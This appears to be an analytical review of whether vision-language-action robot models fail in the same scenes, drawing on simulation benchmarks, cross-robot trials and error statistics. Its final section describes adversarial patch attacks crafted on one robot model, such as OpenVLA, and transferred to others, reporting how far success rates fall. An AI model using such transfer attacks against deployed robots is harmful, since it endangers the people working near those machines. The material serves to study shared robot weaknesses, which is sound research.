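*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares numerical errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster with some noise.

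The correlation doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no knowledge of the events. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a clearer sign of a common weakness.

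Robot tests could produce the same illusion. If a researcher records a mug's position one centimetre too far to the left, every robot that reaches the right place will appear to miss by one centimetre to the right.

### From multiple-choice answers to movements

The results on encoders and backbones are the most relevant to robots, because VLAs contain the same kinds of parts. Errors in these parts, such as missing a glass mug or misunderstanding an instruction, occur before the robot moves. None of these experiments tested an action expert, so they give little indication of how often two robots' movement errors would coincide.

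Movements also have no fixed list of wrong answers, so researchers have to decide how similar two wrong movements must be to count as the same error. If two grippers miss a mug in random horizontal directions, the directions will be within 45 degrees of each other a quarter of the time and within 90 degrees half the time. An agreement rate for robots therefore means little unless researchers state the similarity limit they used and the rate of agreement expected by chance at that limit.

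A multiple-choice answer is final, but a robot can correct a movement partway through, so two robots may make the same error without both failing the task. If correction removes mostly stray errors, however, it could increase the overlap between the remaining failures, because more of them will come from blind spots, which robots with the same backbone are more likely to share. A robot test should therefore compare both the individual movements and whether each robot finishes the task.

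## Different robot models tested on the same scenes

Few researchers have run different robot models on the same scenes and counted how often the models fail together. Of the two studies that come closest, one reports highly correlated failures, while the other reports little agreement about which scenes the models can handle. Both can be right, mainly because the models in the first study hardly ever succeeded.

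### Models that fail most of the time

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on eight household tasks. The models were π0, π0.5, MolmoAct2, the world action model DreamZero, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that predicts movements as tokens. Each model controlled the same simulated arm, and none had trained on the tasks. The researchers discarded any scene that a planning program couldn't solve. But the program knew where every object was, so some of the remaining scenes could still be very hard for a robot that relies on cameras.

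No model had a success rate above 30 per cent on any task. With so few successes, there must be many scenes in which every model fails, regardless of what the models have in common. The last column gives the smallest possible share of these scenes, calculated by assuming that no two models succeeded in the same scene.

| Task | Success of the five models | All five must fail in at least |
|---|---|---|
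| Pick up an object that others surround | 2.8–18.0% | 40% |
| Pick up an object that others cover | 2.8–14.0% | 51% |
| Pack surrounded objects into a box | 2.2–12.1% | 66% |
| Pack covered objects into a box | 4.3–14.2% | 59% |
| Pick up an object by the right part | 9.4–26.6% | 8% |
| Take an object out of a closed drawer | 0% | 100% |
| Stack blocks by size | 0.1–0.2% | 99% |
| Pick up the mug that hides a ball | 0–0.3% | 99% |

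In the mug task, two mugs drop onto a surface and one of them hides a ball. The robot has to remember which one, but none of the models retains earlier observations. This weakness comes from their design, not from shared weights or recordings. Lack of memory isn't their only problem, since a separate grasping policy that chose a mug at random succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

On the first task, Guru and colleagues found that three of the models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero, all succeeded in the same 38 of the 1,000 scenes. They calculated that independent models would have done so in only 5.5 scenes, although the success rates they published imply 4.4. With either figure, 38 shared successes would be almost impossible by chance.

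A shared backbone is an unlikely cause, since MolmoAct2 builds on Molmo2-ER and DreamZero builds on a video-generating model. Differences in difficulty between scenes could account for the whole effect. Suppose each model succeeds 60 per cent of the time in the easiest fifth of scenes and 5 per cent of the time in the rest. Each then succeeds in 16 per cent of scenes overall, close to the real rates, and all three succeed in 43 scenes out of 1,000. The scenes did vary a great deal in difficulty, with success rates more than halving between those with nothing near the target and those with five or more objects near it.

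### Models that succeed about half the time

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 distracting objects on the table. They mainly compared three VLAs trained on the same two collections of recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. CogACT succeeded in 48 per cent of the scenes, π0 in 47 per cent and SpatialVLA in 24 per cent. At least one succeeded in about 67 per cent, so all three failed in about 33 per cent.

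The paper doesn't compare this with chance, but the success rates are enough to do so. If the failures were independent,

P(all three fail) = (1 − 0.48) × (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.21

The three models could have failed together at most 52 per cent of the time, because that was CogACT's own failure rate. They failed together more than one and a half times as often as independent models would, but much less often than that maximum.

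Varying difficulty probably explains part of this excess too. All three models did best at picking up a drinks can and worse at the other five tasks. If π0 and CogACT each succeeded in about 70 per cent of the easier half of scenes and 25 per cent of the harder half, and SpatialVLA succeeded in 40 and 8 per cent, all three would fail in about 29 per cent of scenes even without sharing a weakness.

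Rasouli and colleagues write that CogACT shares only about 45 per cent of its successes with π0. The caption of the diagram this figure comes from suggests that it is a share of all the scenes that any of the models solved. It can't be a share of CogACT's own successes, because the two models together solved at most 67 per cent of scenes, so both must have succeeded in at least 28 per cent, which is 58 per cent of CogACT's successes. If the figure is a share of all solved scenes, both models succeeded in about 30 per cent of scenes, compared with 23 per cent if they were independent. The κ of Geirhos and colleagues would then be about 0.3, a moderate overlap.

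### Why both results can hold

The table compares the three models from each study. Guru and colleagues don't report how often all three of their models failed, but their other figures imply a rate between 58 and 77 per cent. The rate would be 58 per cent only if there were no scene where exactly two of the three succeeded, so it is probably higher.

| | *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, surrounded object | *Distracted Robot* |
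|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 14%, 17%, 18% | 24%, 47%, 48% |
| All three fail if independent | 58% | 21% |
| All three fail in fact | 58–77% | about 33% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 82% | 52% |

When models fail most of the time, counting their joint failures reveals little about what they share. In the first study, even the greatest possible overlap in failures would be only 1.4 times what independence predicts. Joint successes are more informative there, because independent models would hardly ever all succeed. But π0 and CogACT succeed so often that their joint successes could be at most about twice the number expected by chance, so a sevenfold excess like the one Guru and colleagues found is impossible. The two studies therefore don't show that one group of models is more alike than the other.

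π0 succeeds in 47 per cent of all scenes. If 30 per cent of all scenes are ones where both π0 and CogACT succeed, π0 succeeds in about a third of the scenes where CogACT fails. A customer who used π0 as a backup for CogACT would still benefit, but less than π0's overall success rate suggests.

### Different strengths or luck

Rasouli and colleagues treat the combined 67 per cent as evidence that the models complement one another, but three copies of one model can also appear to do so. Many VLAs use random numbers to generate their movements, so the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model had a 48 per cent chance of success in every scene, at least one of three copies would succeed 86 per cent of the time.

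*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) measured this effect in five versions of a vision-language model that started from the same base and differed only in the random seed used in training. A hypothetical selector that always picks the best version for each problem appeared to beat any single version by 0.113 on the paper's measure of reliability. When the researchers reshuffled the results among the versions to remove any real specialisation, 0.096 of that advantage remained, so most of the apparent difference in strengths was luck. These models answered questions and didn't control robots, but the same test would work on records of robot trials.

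There is some evidence that robot policies have different strengths. *SWAP* (2026) describes a program that chooses between several policies while a robot works. The program succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time on a group of DROID tasks, compared with 63.3 per cent for the best single policy. Switching could not have helped this much if every policy had got stuck at the same points. Switching at random also did slightly better than the best single policy, and the developers suggest this is because a new policy takes over from one that has stalled.

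Researchers should also run each model twice on the same scenes to separate chance variation from real differences between models. If π0's results match CogACT's as often as they match between π0's own two runs, the test shows no difference in the two models' weaknesses.

### How much the shared recordings explain

Developers had fine-tuned all five models on DROID, and Guru and colleagues suspect that its recordings caused the failures. They had an AI model count the objects near the target in 396 of these recordings, and only 69 (17 per cent) had four or more. The instructions also almost never mentioned a hidden object or a particular place to grip.

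This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because none of the five models had trained on other recordings instead of DROID. Cluttered recordings are also uncommon in DROID but not absent, making up about 13,000 (17 per cent) of its roughly 76,000 recordings. The researchers also tested TiPToP, a planning program that uses a vision-language model and has had no DROID training. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of the five models on the surrounded-object task, but it also did much worse as clutter increased, so some of the difficulty must come from the scenes.

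Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *RoboPRO*, a set of 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned three versions of π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations each, varying only how many contained clutter, and tested each version on 12 of the tasks.

| Demonstrations | Success in tidy scenes | Success in cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy only | 71% | 24% |
| Cluttered only | 67% | 55% |
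| Half of each | 78% | 50% |

In cluttered scenes, the same base model was less than half as successful when its demonstrations contained no clutter as when they did. This supports the view that makers who fine-tune on the same narrow recordings can end up with the same weakness. It also suggests that a maker can remove much of that weakness without changing providers. Rasouli and colleagues found a similar effect on a real arm, where adding cluttered demonstrations raised π0's success rate from 47 to 65 per cent. But that version was also trained on about twice as many demonstrations in total, so the clutter may not explain the whole improvement.

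However, shared recordings can't explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, because the three models in *Distracted Robot* had also trained on the same data.

### The same kind of failure in different scenes

Two robots can have the same typical failure and still fail in different scenes. Guru and colleagues hand-sorted their three models' runs on a sample of about 200 scenes. Of the 519 failed runs, 177 ended without the robot touching any object it could have picked up. In another 159, the robot touched the right object but couldn't grip it, in 157 it went for the wrong object, and in 26 it bumped into clutter. With those proportions, two robots that fail for unrelated reasons would fail in the same way about 30 per cent of the time when both fail. Guru and colleagues don't report how often two models failed in the same way in the same scene.

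Larger comparisons would need a computer to sort the runs, and current models aren't reliable enough. The vision-language models that Guru and colleagues tried correctly classified at most about 63 per cent of any robot model's runs. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labelled 62 of 92 successful runs as failed grasps.

In *Distracted Robot*, models with nearly the same success rate failed differently. CogACT was better at reaching the right object but worse at gripping it, while π0 was better at gripping but worse at finishing the task afterwards. *FailureSpot* (2026), which develops a way to detect failures as they happen, also reports that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways.

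On a cheap real arm, by contrast, the models failed in much the same ways. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) fine-tuned four models on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen into a holder. Each model then attempted each task 20 times. A failed attempt can count under more than one kind of failure. One kind, "state mismatch", means the robot carried on as if something had happened that hadn't, for example by moving its arm as if it held an object it had failed to pick up.

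| Model | Successes in 80 attempts | Unstable grasp, share of failures | Repeated movements, share of failures | State mismatch, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 93% | 94% | 70% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 45 | 91% | 91% | 46% |

Unstable grasps and repeated movements were almost universal, so any two of these models would nearly always fail in a similar way. A shared backbone can't be the main reason, because ACT doesn't have a pretrained vision-language model. More likely causes are the arm's imprecise motors and loose joints, and the demonstrations that all four models learned from. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes many poor grasps partly to noisy depth sensors, and badly timed releases to slow controllers. Two brands with unrelated models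 could therefore share such failures because they buy the same parts.

State mismatch varied much more, from 46 per cent of π0.5's failures to 98 per cent of ACT's. If a backbone affects how well a robot follows what is happening around it, models with different backbones should differ in this kind of error. But the kind of failure also depended on the task. In the packing task, every failure of every model involved an unstable grasp, repeated movements and state mismatch. Yu and Qiu didn't compare the models attempt by attempt, so their results don't show whether the models fail in the same situations.

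It is also unclear whether two robots that fail in the same scene make the same wrong movement. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared the gripper paths of four VLAs from the same starting positions. Two models' paths were more alike when both succeeded than when only one did. Cases where both failed were too rare to compare reliably.

### Weak points that averages hide

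Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran six models on the same 400 simulated set-ups from LIBERO, a collection of household tasks. They changed the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting position, the image quality, the arm's response and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all at once. They tested each change at three strengths.

The models had very different weak points. When the changes were strongest, UniVLA succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time with a changed camera but 88.8 per cent with changed lighting. PredVLA, a very small model, performed fairly well under several of the physical changes but failed almost completely when the researchers reworded the instructions. A customer could use such differences to choose a second brand, provided that they remain after the robot makers fine-tune the models.

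Combining the changes produced failures that the separate tests had missed. With all six changes applied at the mildest strength, a model called VLA-JEPA failed in 52 of the 400 set-ups, including 39 where it had passed every separate test. Two brands that each handle dim light and unusual wording separately could therefore both fail when a customer gives an unusual instruction in a dim room.

Much of this did not show in the averages. For OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, at medium strength, 54 set-ups that had passed all six separate tests failed the combined test, and 55 that had failed at least one separate test passed it. The result changed in 109 set-ups, but the total number of successes changed by only one.

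Sawada and Kasahara compared conditions but didn't calculate how often different models failed in the same set-up. They published the result of every run, so anyone could do the calculation. It wouldn't show why the failures overlap, because the six models differ in architecture, pretraining and data all at once.

Ordinary tests can miss failures that occur only when an object is in particular places. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested five VLAs with an irrelevant object in different parts of the workspace, and in certain positions it made them fail up to 58 per cent of the time. If two brands inherited the same blind spots from a shared base model, a comparison that places objects at random might include too few of those positions to reveal the overlap.

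### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested whether, with equal training data, robots that share base weights fail in the same scenes more often than robots with different base weights. Several studies have made part of this comparison.

Some studies change only the backbone. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, replacing only the backbone's weights raised success rates by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones on real robots and found that only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt, while Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks. *GroundingPI* (2026) gives every pretrained model the same newly built action expert, so differences in the results should come from the pretrained model. These experiments show that the backbone affects how often robots succeed and at which tasks, but they report success rates and don't match failures scene by scene.

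Conversely, *VLAFlow* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the backbone and recordings the same and trained with four different objectives, which also led to different results.

*RoboPRO* is the closest to the missing comparison. Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, a model from another team, on the same 16,000 demonstrations. The table gives their success rates in tidy scenes.

| Model | Office | Study | Small kitchen | Large kitchen |
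|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 39% | 74% | 61% | 66% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 85% | 68% | 73% |
| X-VLA | 33% | 69% | 22% | 75% |

Both Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, did worst in the office, while X-VLA did worst in the small kitchen. One would expect this if related models keep similar weaknesses after identical fine-tuning. But this is one pattern across four rooms, and π0 and π0.5 started from different base weights. X-VLA also differs from them in size and design, and two models with the same average in a room may fail at different tasks there.

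A fuller test would need two base models, A and B, and two sets of recordings, 1 and 2. Fine-tuning each base on each set gives four robots, A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 and A2 share a base but not recordings, A1 and B1 share recordings but not a base, and A1 and B2 share neither. If both pairs that share only a base fail together clearly more often than the pairs that share neither, the base model is probably responsible. The test would also show whether sharing recordings matters more than sharing a base.

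Such a test needn't be large at today's failure rates. If each robot fails in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and related pairs fail together in 120 while unrelated pairs do so in 80, the difference is about three times the typical sampling error. The scenes would need to be about equally different from both makers' recordings. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found that a 22-million-parameter policy could match a 900-million-parameter VLA when its demonstrations came from conditions very close to the test. A test that resembled one maker's recordings could therefore make the base model look less important than it is.

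## Whether different bodies and workplaces keep failures apart

Most tests so far put different models into the same robot. Robot makers that share a provider do the reverse, putting the same model into machines with different cameras, grippers, reach and motor controllers. Their customers also use those machines in different places. If these differences matter enough, two brands could run identical weights and still rarely fail in the same situations.

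Jayaraj (2026) runs hardware engineering at Four Growers, an agricultural robotics company. In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, he argues that engineers often learn little about one production line from a fault on another, because cameras shift after installation, grippers change, fixtures move and dirt builds up. He also describes a four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its legs when it received the mirrored command for a left turn. Equivalent commands can therefore have different effects even within one machine.

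The article contains no counts of faults. It also describes how technicians first look for what has changed at their own site when a robot stops, which could hide a shared cause. If the model were at fault, technicians at several sites might each search for a slipped fixture before anyone compared the failures.

### Moving the camera or the arm

The best measurements of how much a robot's set-up matters come from LIBERO, the collection of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of these tasks by changing the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.

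Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on these variants in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. On the unchanged tasks, all six succeeded between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent of the time. The last column below comes from LIBERO-Para, a separate set of tasks with reworded instructions.

| Model | Changed camera | Changed starting pose | Changed lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 71.3% |
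| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 93.7% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 40.2% | 55.6% | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 51.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.7% | 52.6% | 98.5% | 70.5% |

Average success was 58.26 per cent with a changed camera and 60.35 per cent with a changed starting pose, but 95.42 per cent with changed lighting. Wang and colleagues fully vouch for their test procedure on only three of the models (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM), but the averages for those three are almost the same.

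The starting-pose test in LIBERO-Plus keeps the same arm and changes only its initial joint angles, although Wang and colleagues describe this as a change of "robot appearance or embodiment". The result therefore doesn't show the effect of a longer arm or a different gripper.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains why these two changes do the most damage: they alter which movement a given image calls for. Suppose a camera turns slightly and the model carries on as if it hadn't. The apparent position of an object then shifts by

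shift = distance from camera × tan(angle)

A turn of 2 degrees shifts a mug one metre away by 3.5 centimetres, and a turn of 10 degrees shifts it by about 18 centimetres. The gripper could miss even though the model has recognised the mug correctly.

All six models did worst when the camera or starting pose changed. This supports the argument for independence, because two brands that mount their cameras differently could fail on different attempts with the same weights. It also shows that buying a robot with another provider's model may not remove the weakness. But a badly placed camera makes only its own machine fail more often, and doesn't make another brand's robot fail with the same mug.

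Robots with different bodies still share lighting, objects and instructions when they work in the same place. The models tested on LIBERO-Plus coped well with changes in lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, but cautions that the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty. Rewording the instruction lowered the tested models' average success to about 71 per cent. A new gripper or camera mount doesn't change the words a robot receives, so very different machines could plausibly fail together by misunderstanding the same instruction.

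Models also differ in how much a changed camera or starting pose weakens them. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time with a changed starting pose but only 60.9 per cent with a changed camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus overall but succeeded only 9.8 per cent of the time when the camera moved.

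Robot makers can reduce failures caused by camera changes. In Fei and colleagues' tests, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with an extra camera on the wrist succeeded 56.4 per cent of the time after changes to the main camera, compared with 10.4 per cent for a version without one. The team also fine-tuned a version of the model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised success from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting pose. If makers use their own recordings to fix failures specific to their cameras, a larger share of the remaining failures could be ones their robots have in common.

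### Seven models that failed everywhere, and four arms without a model

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested seven models on 68 pick-and-place scenes in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, and all seven failed in every scene. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that, after Kim fine-tuned it, succeeded 97.65 per cent of the time on a LIBERO suite, which runs in a different simulator. Six models failed mainly by closing the gripper without touching the object. The seventh, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenes.

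This apparently perfect overlap is an extreme case of the problem in Guru and colleagues' tests, where the models failed so often that little could be learned from their joint failures. Geirhos and colleagues' κ can't be calculated here, because observed and chance agreement are both 100 per cent, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. All seven models also controlled the same type of arm, so the test doesn't compare bodies.

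Kim, who works for the company that makes the test software, blames differences in the simulators' images, physics and objects. He cites a scripted controller's success in all 68 scenes as evidence that the test itself worked. But a script doesn't depend on how a model interprets the camera image or on the software that converts a model's outputs into movements, so its success can't rule out a fault in how the test connected the models. Kim himself suspects that SmolVLA's movements were wrongly scaled.

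In a separate experiment, Kim did compare bodies, running a scripted controller 10,000 times on each of four simulated arms.

| Arm | Gripper | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e | suction | 85 cm | 74.3% |
| UR10e | suction | 130 cm | 61.6% |
| Franka Panda | two fingers | 85.5 cm | 33.3% |
| UR3e | suction | 50 cm | 9.6% |

The body clearly affected how the robots failed. The suction arms failed only by missing the grasp, while about a quarter of the Franka's failures were dropped objects. The UR3e had great difficulty because the work area was centred about 50 centimetres from its base, at the limit of its reach. But these differences are partly artificial. The simulator fixed objects rigidly to the suction cup on contact, so they couldn't fall. The simulator also varied friction and object shape for the Franka but not for the UR5e.

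With objects heavier than roughly 0.94 kilograms, both kinds of gripper usually failed, with the Franka succeeding in at most 21 per cent of attempts and the UR5e in at most 31 per cent. Robots with different bodies can therefore share failures without any learned model, so isolating the effect of a shared model still requires comparing robots that have the same model weights with robots that have unrelated ones.

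### One model on three real robots

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) contains results that allow such a comparison. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested π0.5, GR00T N1.6, WALL-OSS and their own LingBot-VLA on real robots doing tabletop tasks, with 15 attempts per task. They fine-tuned each model from its public weights on 130 demonstrations per task and robot. Three wheeled robots, the AgiBot G1, the AgileX and the Galaxea R1 Pro, did largely the same tasks with standardised objects. A fourth robot, which walks on two legs, had a partly different set of tasks.

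The same model could perform very differently on different bodies. On one task, π0.5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time on the AgileX and never on the other two wheeled robots. Across the 100 tasks with published results for all three, it failed every attempt at 67 tasks on the AgiBot, 49 on the AgileX and 50 on the Galaxea. It failed every attempt on all three robots in 22 tasks, compared with about 16 expected if the failures were independent.

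Hard tasks alone could cause that excess. One way to check is to compare π0.5 with the version of LingBot-VLA that doesn't use depth information, which builds on a Qwen backbone and succeeded about as often as π0.5. Wu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be worked out from their task-by-task results. The table gives the average number of tasks on which neither member of a pair ever succeeded.

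| Pair | Both never succeed, out of 100 tasks | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different robots | 36.2 | 29.0 |
| Different models, different robots | 36.2 | 29.0 |
| Different models, same robot | 39.3 | 29.5 |

When the robots differed, sharing a model did not visibly increase the overlap in their failures. Their failures overlapped more than independent failures would, but the excess was the same with unrelated models, so task difficulty is the most likely explanation. Running two models on the same robot raised the overlap slightly, perhaps because they used the same hardware and learned from the same recordings.

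This is the most direct evidence that different bodies make failures less likely to coincide, but it is limited. It covers only two models, and the average hides a large difference between them, because LingBot-VLA's failures coincided across robots much more than π0.5's did. A robot with a 5 per cent chance of success would fail all 15 attempts almost half the time, so some of the zeros are due to chance. The results also concern whole tasks, and two robots that can both put away mugs might still fail on the same glass mug.

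A model's success also depends on how much of its training data came from similar robots. GR00T N1.6 succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time on the Galaxea but only 3 to 6 per cent on the other robots, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the large amount of Galaxea data in its pretraining. A maker whose robot resembles those in the provider's data may therefore get a much better product from the same weights.

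Google DeepMind has gone further and run identical weights on different robots. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model controls a two-armed ALOHA robot, a pair of Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid without extra training for any of them. ALOHA could perform tasks that only the Franka arms had demonstrated, and vice versa. The humanoid also picked up skills from ALOHA's data, though the training method that helps skills transfer had less effect on the humanoid. The earlier *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reported that its model's robustness to visual changes seemed to survive fine-tuning for the Franka arms.

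If skills and robustness carry over between robot bodies, mistakes may too. Neither study tests this, because both report average scores for each robot and don't match failures across robots. Parada shows Gemini Robotics models working on several more bodies but gives no failure figures.

### Which errors survive a change of body

No experiment has yet tracked whether individual errors carry over from one robot body to another. The results above still give some reason to expect that certain errors will carry over more than others, even when the model weights are the same.

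| Error | Likely to recur on another body? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the instruction | yes | every robot receives the same words |
| Mistaking one object for another | often | the object is the same, though another camera angle may help |
| Reaching for an object's usual place | if the makers' recordings are alike | the model has learned a position from its demonstrations |
| Misjudging distance | less often | it depends on where the cameras are |
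| Gripping too weakly | less often | it depends on the gripper, except with very heavy objects |
| Moving too late or unevenly | seldom | it depends largely on the controller and motors |

The third row draws on Fei and colleagues, who found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, while several models still performed well with extra objects on the table. The models seemed to have learned where the target usually was.

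The beta-factor formula can turn this into a rough estimate if s, the share of failures that survive a change of body, replaces β. Guru and colleagues sorted failures by hand. In about 30 per cent, the robot went for the wrong object, an error that would probably carry over to a different body. In another 34 per cent, it never touched any object it could have picked up, and the cause could have been either its perception or its reach. This suggests that s is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.64.

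In the hundred-scene test, two brands with the same model would then fail together in about 3.5 to 6.5 scenes, compared with 1 if their failures were independent. This estimate may be too high, because a different camera angle will sometimes prevent a mistaken identification, or too low, because heavy objects and other physical difficulties affect many bodies at once.

Better hardware would reduce total failures but leave most of the shared ones. Suppose s is 0.3 and both makers halve the failures that depend on their own machines. Each robot would then fail in 6.5 scenes instead of 10, but they would still fail together in about 3.1. The chance that one robot fails when the other does would therefore rise from about 35 to 48 per cent.

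## Attacks built on one robot model and tried on others

Two robots may fail in the same ordinary scene just because the scene is hard. Transfer attacks largely avoid this problem by starting with scenes that robots normally handle. Researchers add something that makes one model fail, such as a small printed pattern, then show the same thing to a second model that they didn't use when designing it. If the second model also fails, and a random pattern affects it much less, the two models probably share a weakness.

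### A patch made on OpenVLA and tried on π0

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, first compared how two robot models represent the same pictures. They predicted each number in one model's image features as a weighted sum of the numbers in the other's. The best such linear map explained about 65 per cent of the variance, so a pattern that shifts one model's features is likely to shift the other's too. Two models that both represent a scene correctly would also have related features, so this doesn't prove that the models make the same mistakes.

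The team then used only OpenVLA to design a patch, a coloured square that fills 5 per cent of the camera image. They made one version from simulated images and another from real recordings, but tested both in LIBERO, the collection of simulated household tasks. The table gives average success rates over LIBERO's four suites.

| Model under attack | Relation to OpenVLA | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
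|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | the source model | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all suites | fine-tuned from OpenVLA | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each suite | fine-tuned from OpenVLA | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | different backbone and training data | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patch severely impaired models closely related to OpenVLA but had very little effect on π0. Both OpenVLA and π0 use a form of SigLIP, so sharing an encoder family wasn't enough for the patch to transfer well.

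Even π0's small drop may overstate what the two models share. Lu and colleagues don't report how π0 performed with a random pattern in view. A random pattern lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 percentage points, and much of π0's 6-point drop could likewise come from having any patch in the image.

The two OpenVLA-OFT rows differ a great deal, although both models descend from OpenVLA. The recordings each model learned from may explain the difference. The team made the patch from simulated images, using a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite. The OpenVLA-OFT version for all suites had also learned from that suite, but only one of the four separate versions had. That version's success rate fell from 94 to 3 per cent, while the other three still succeeded 43 to 66 per cent of the time.

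Older attacks that Lu and colleagues tried show a similar pattern. Four of the six cut the Long version's success rate to 3 or 4 per cent when they were built on the OpenVLA model fine-tuned on Long, but left it at 80 to 90 per cent when they were built on one trained on real recordings. Shared fine-tuning data therefore seems to matter, as well as shared base weights. But the patches made in LIBERO also came from images that resembled the test scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

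The team also tried the patch on a real robot, which failed all three attempts at each of three tasks. They describe the robot's model only as a black box, so readers can learn little from this test about how far the patch can transfer between models.

### VLA-Hijack: twelve victims from three families

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used OpenVLA and real recordings to make a patch that interferes with how a model finds its own arm in the camera image. Like Lu and colleagues, they measured the patch's transfer in LIBERO. They report an average failure rate of 63.68 per cent across 12 victim models.

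The 12 victim models are versions of three models, OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each fine-tuned separately on the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA and UniVLA are both built on Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model. CronusVLA adapts policies that use a single camera frame to use several. The table gives the average failure rate of each model's four versions.

| Family | No patch | Random pattern | Picture of a robot arm | VLA-Hijack patch |
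|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 32% | 50% | almost 100% |
| UniVLA | 5% | 7% | 10% | 74% |
| CronusVLA | 8% | 10% | 10% | 18% |

The average failure rate depends heavily on the OpenVLA versions and would be 46 per cent if they were excluded. Even without a patch, the 12 models failed 13 per cent of the time.

UniVLA's average also combines very different results. The same patch made the UniVLA version for the Object suite fail every time, but the version for the Goal suite failed only 18 per cent of the time. A shared base model doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

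The attack also worked in the other direction. Patches that Fu and colleagues made on UniVLA caused OpenVLA's versions to fail 78 to 96 per cent of the time on average, depending on the UniVLA version used. The same patches caused CronusVLA's versions to fail only 14 to 19 per cent of the time. OpenVLA and UniVLA seem to share a good deal that CronusVLA lacks.

### Weaknesses from a common ancestor

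The experiments support the claim that weaknesses in shared vision encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP often spread to the systems built on them, but that later training can remove much of their effect. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that these weaknesses spread to all such systems.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. They made patches using only the vision-language model that a robot model was built on, which is Prismatic-7B for OpenVLA and UniVLA. The patches substantially lowered the robots' success, and they worked best when made with the same vision-language model the targeted robot model was built on. This is good evidence that a robot model can inherit a weakness from the model it was built on.

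But the effect nearly vanished in two kinds of robot model. In one, robot training had greatly changed the features the model inherited. In the other, the action head refined each movement in several steps, which smoothed out the disturbance. A robot maker that retrains its backbone heavily may therefore remove weaknesses it would otherwise share with its competitors.

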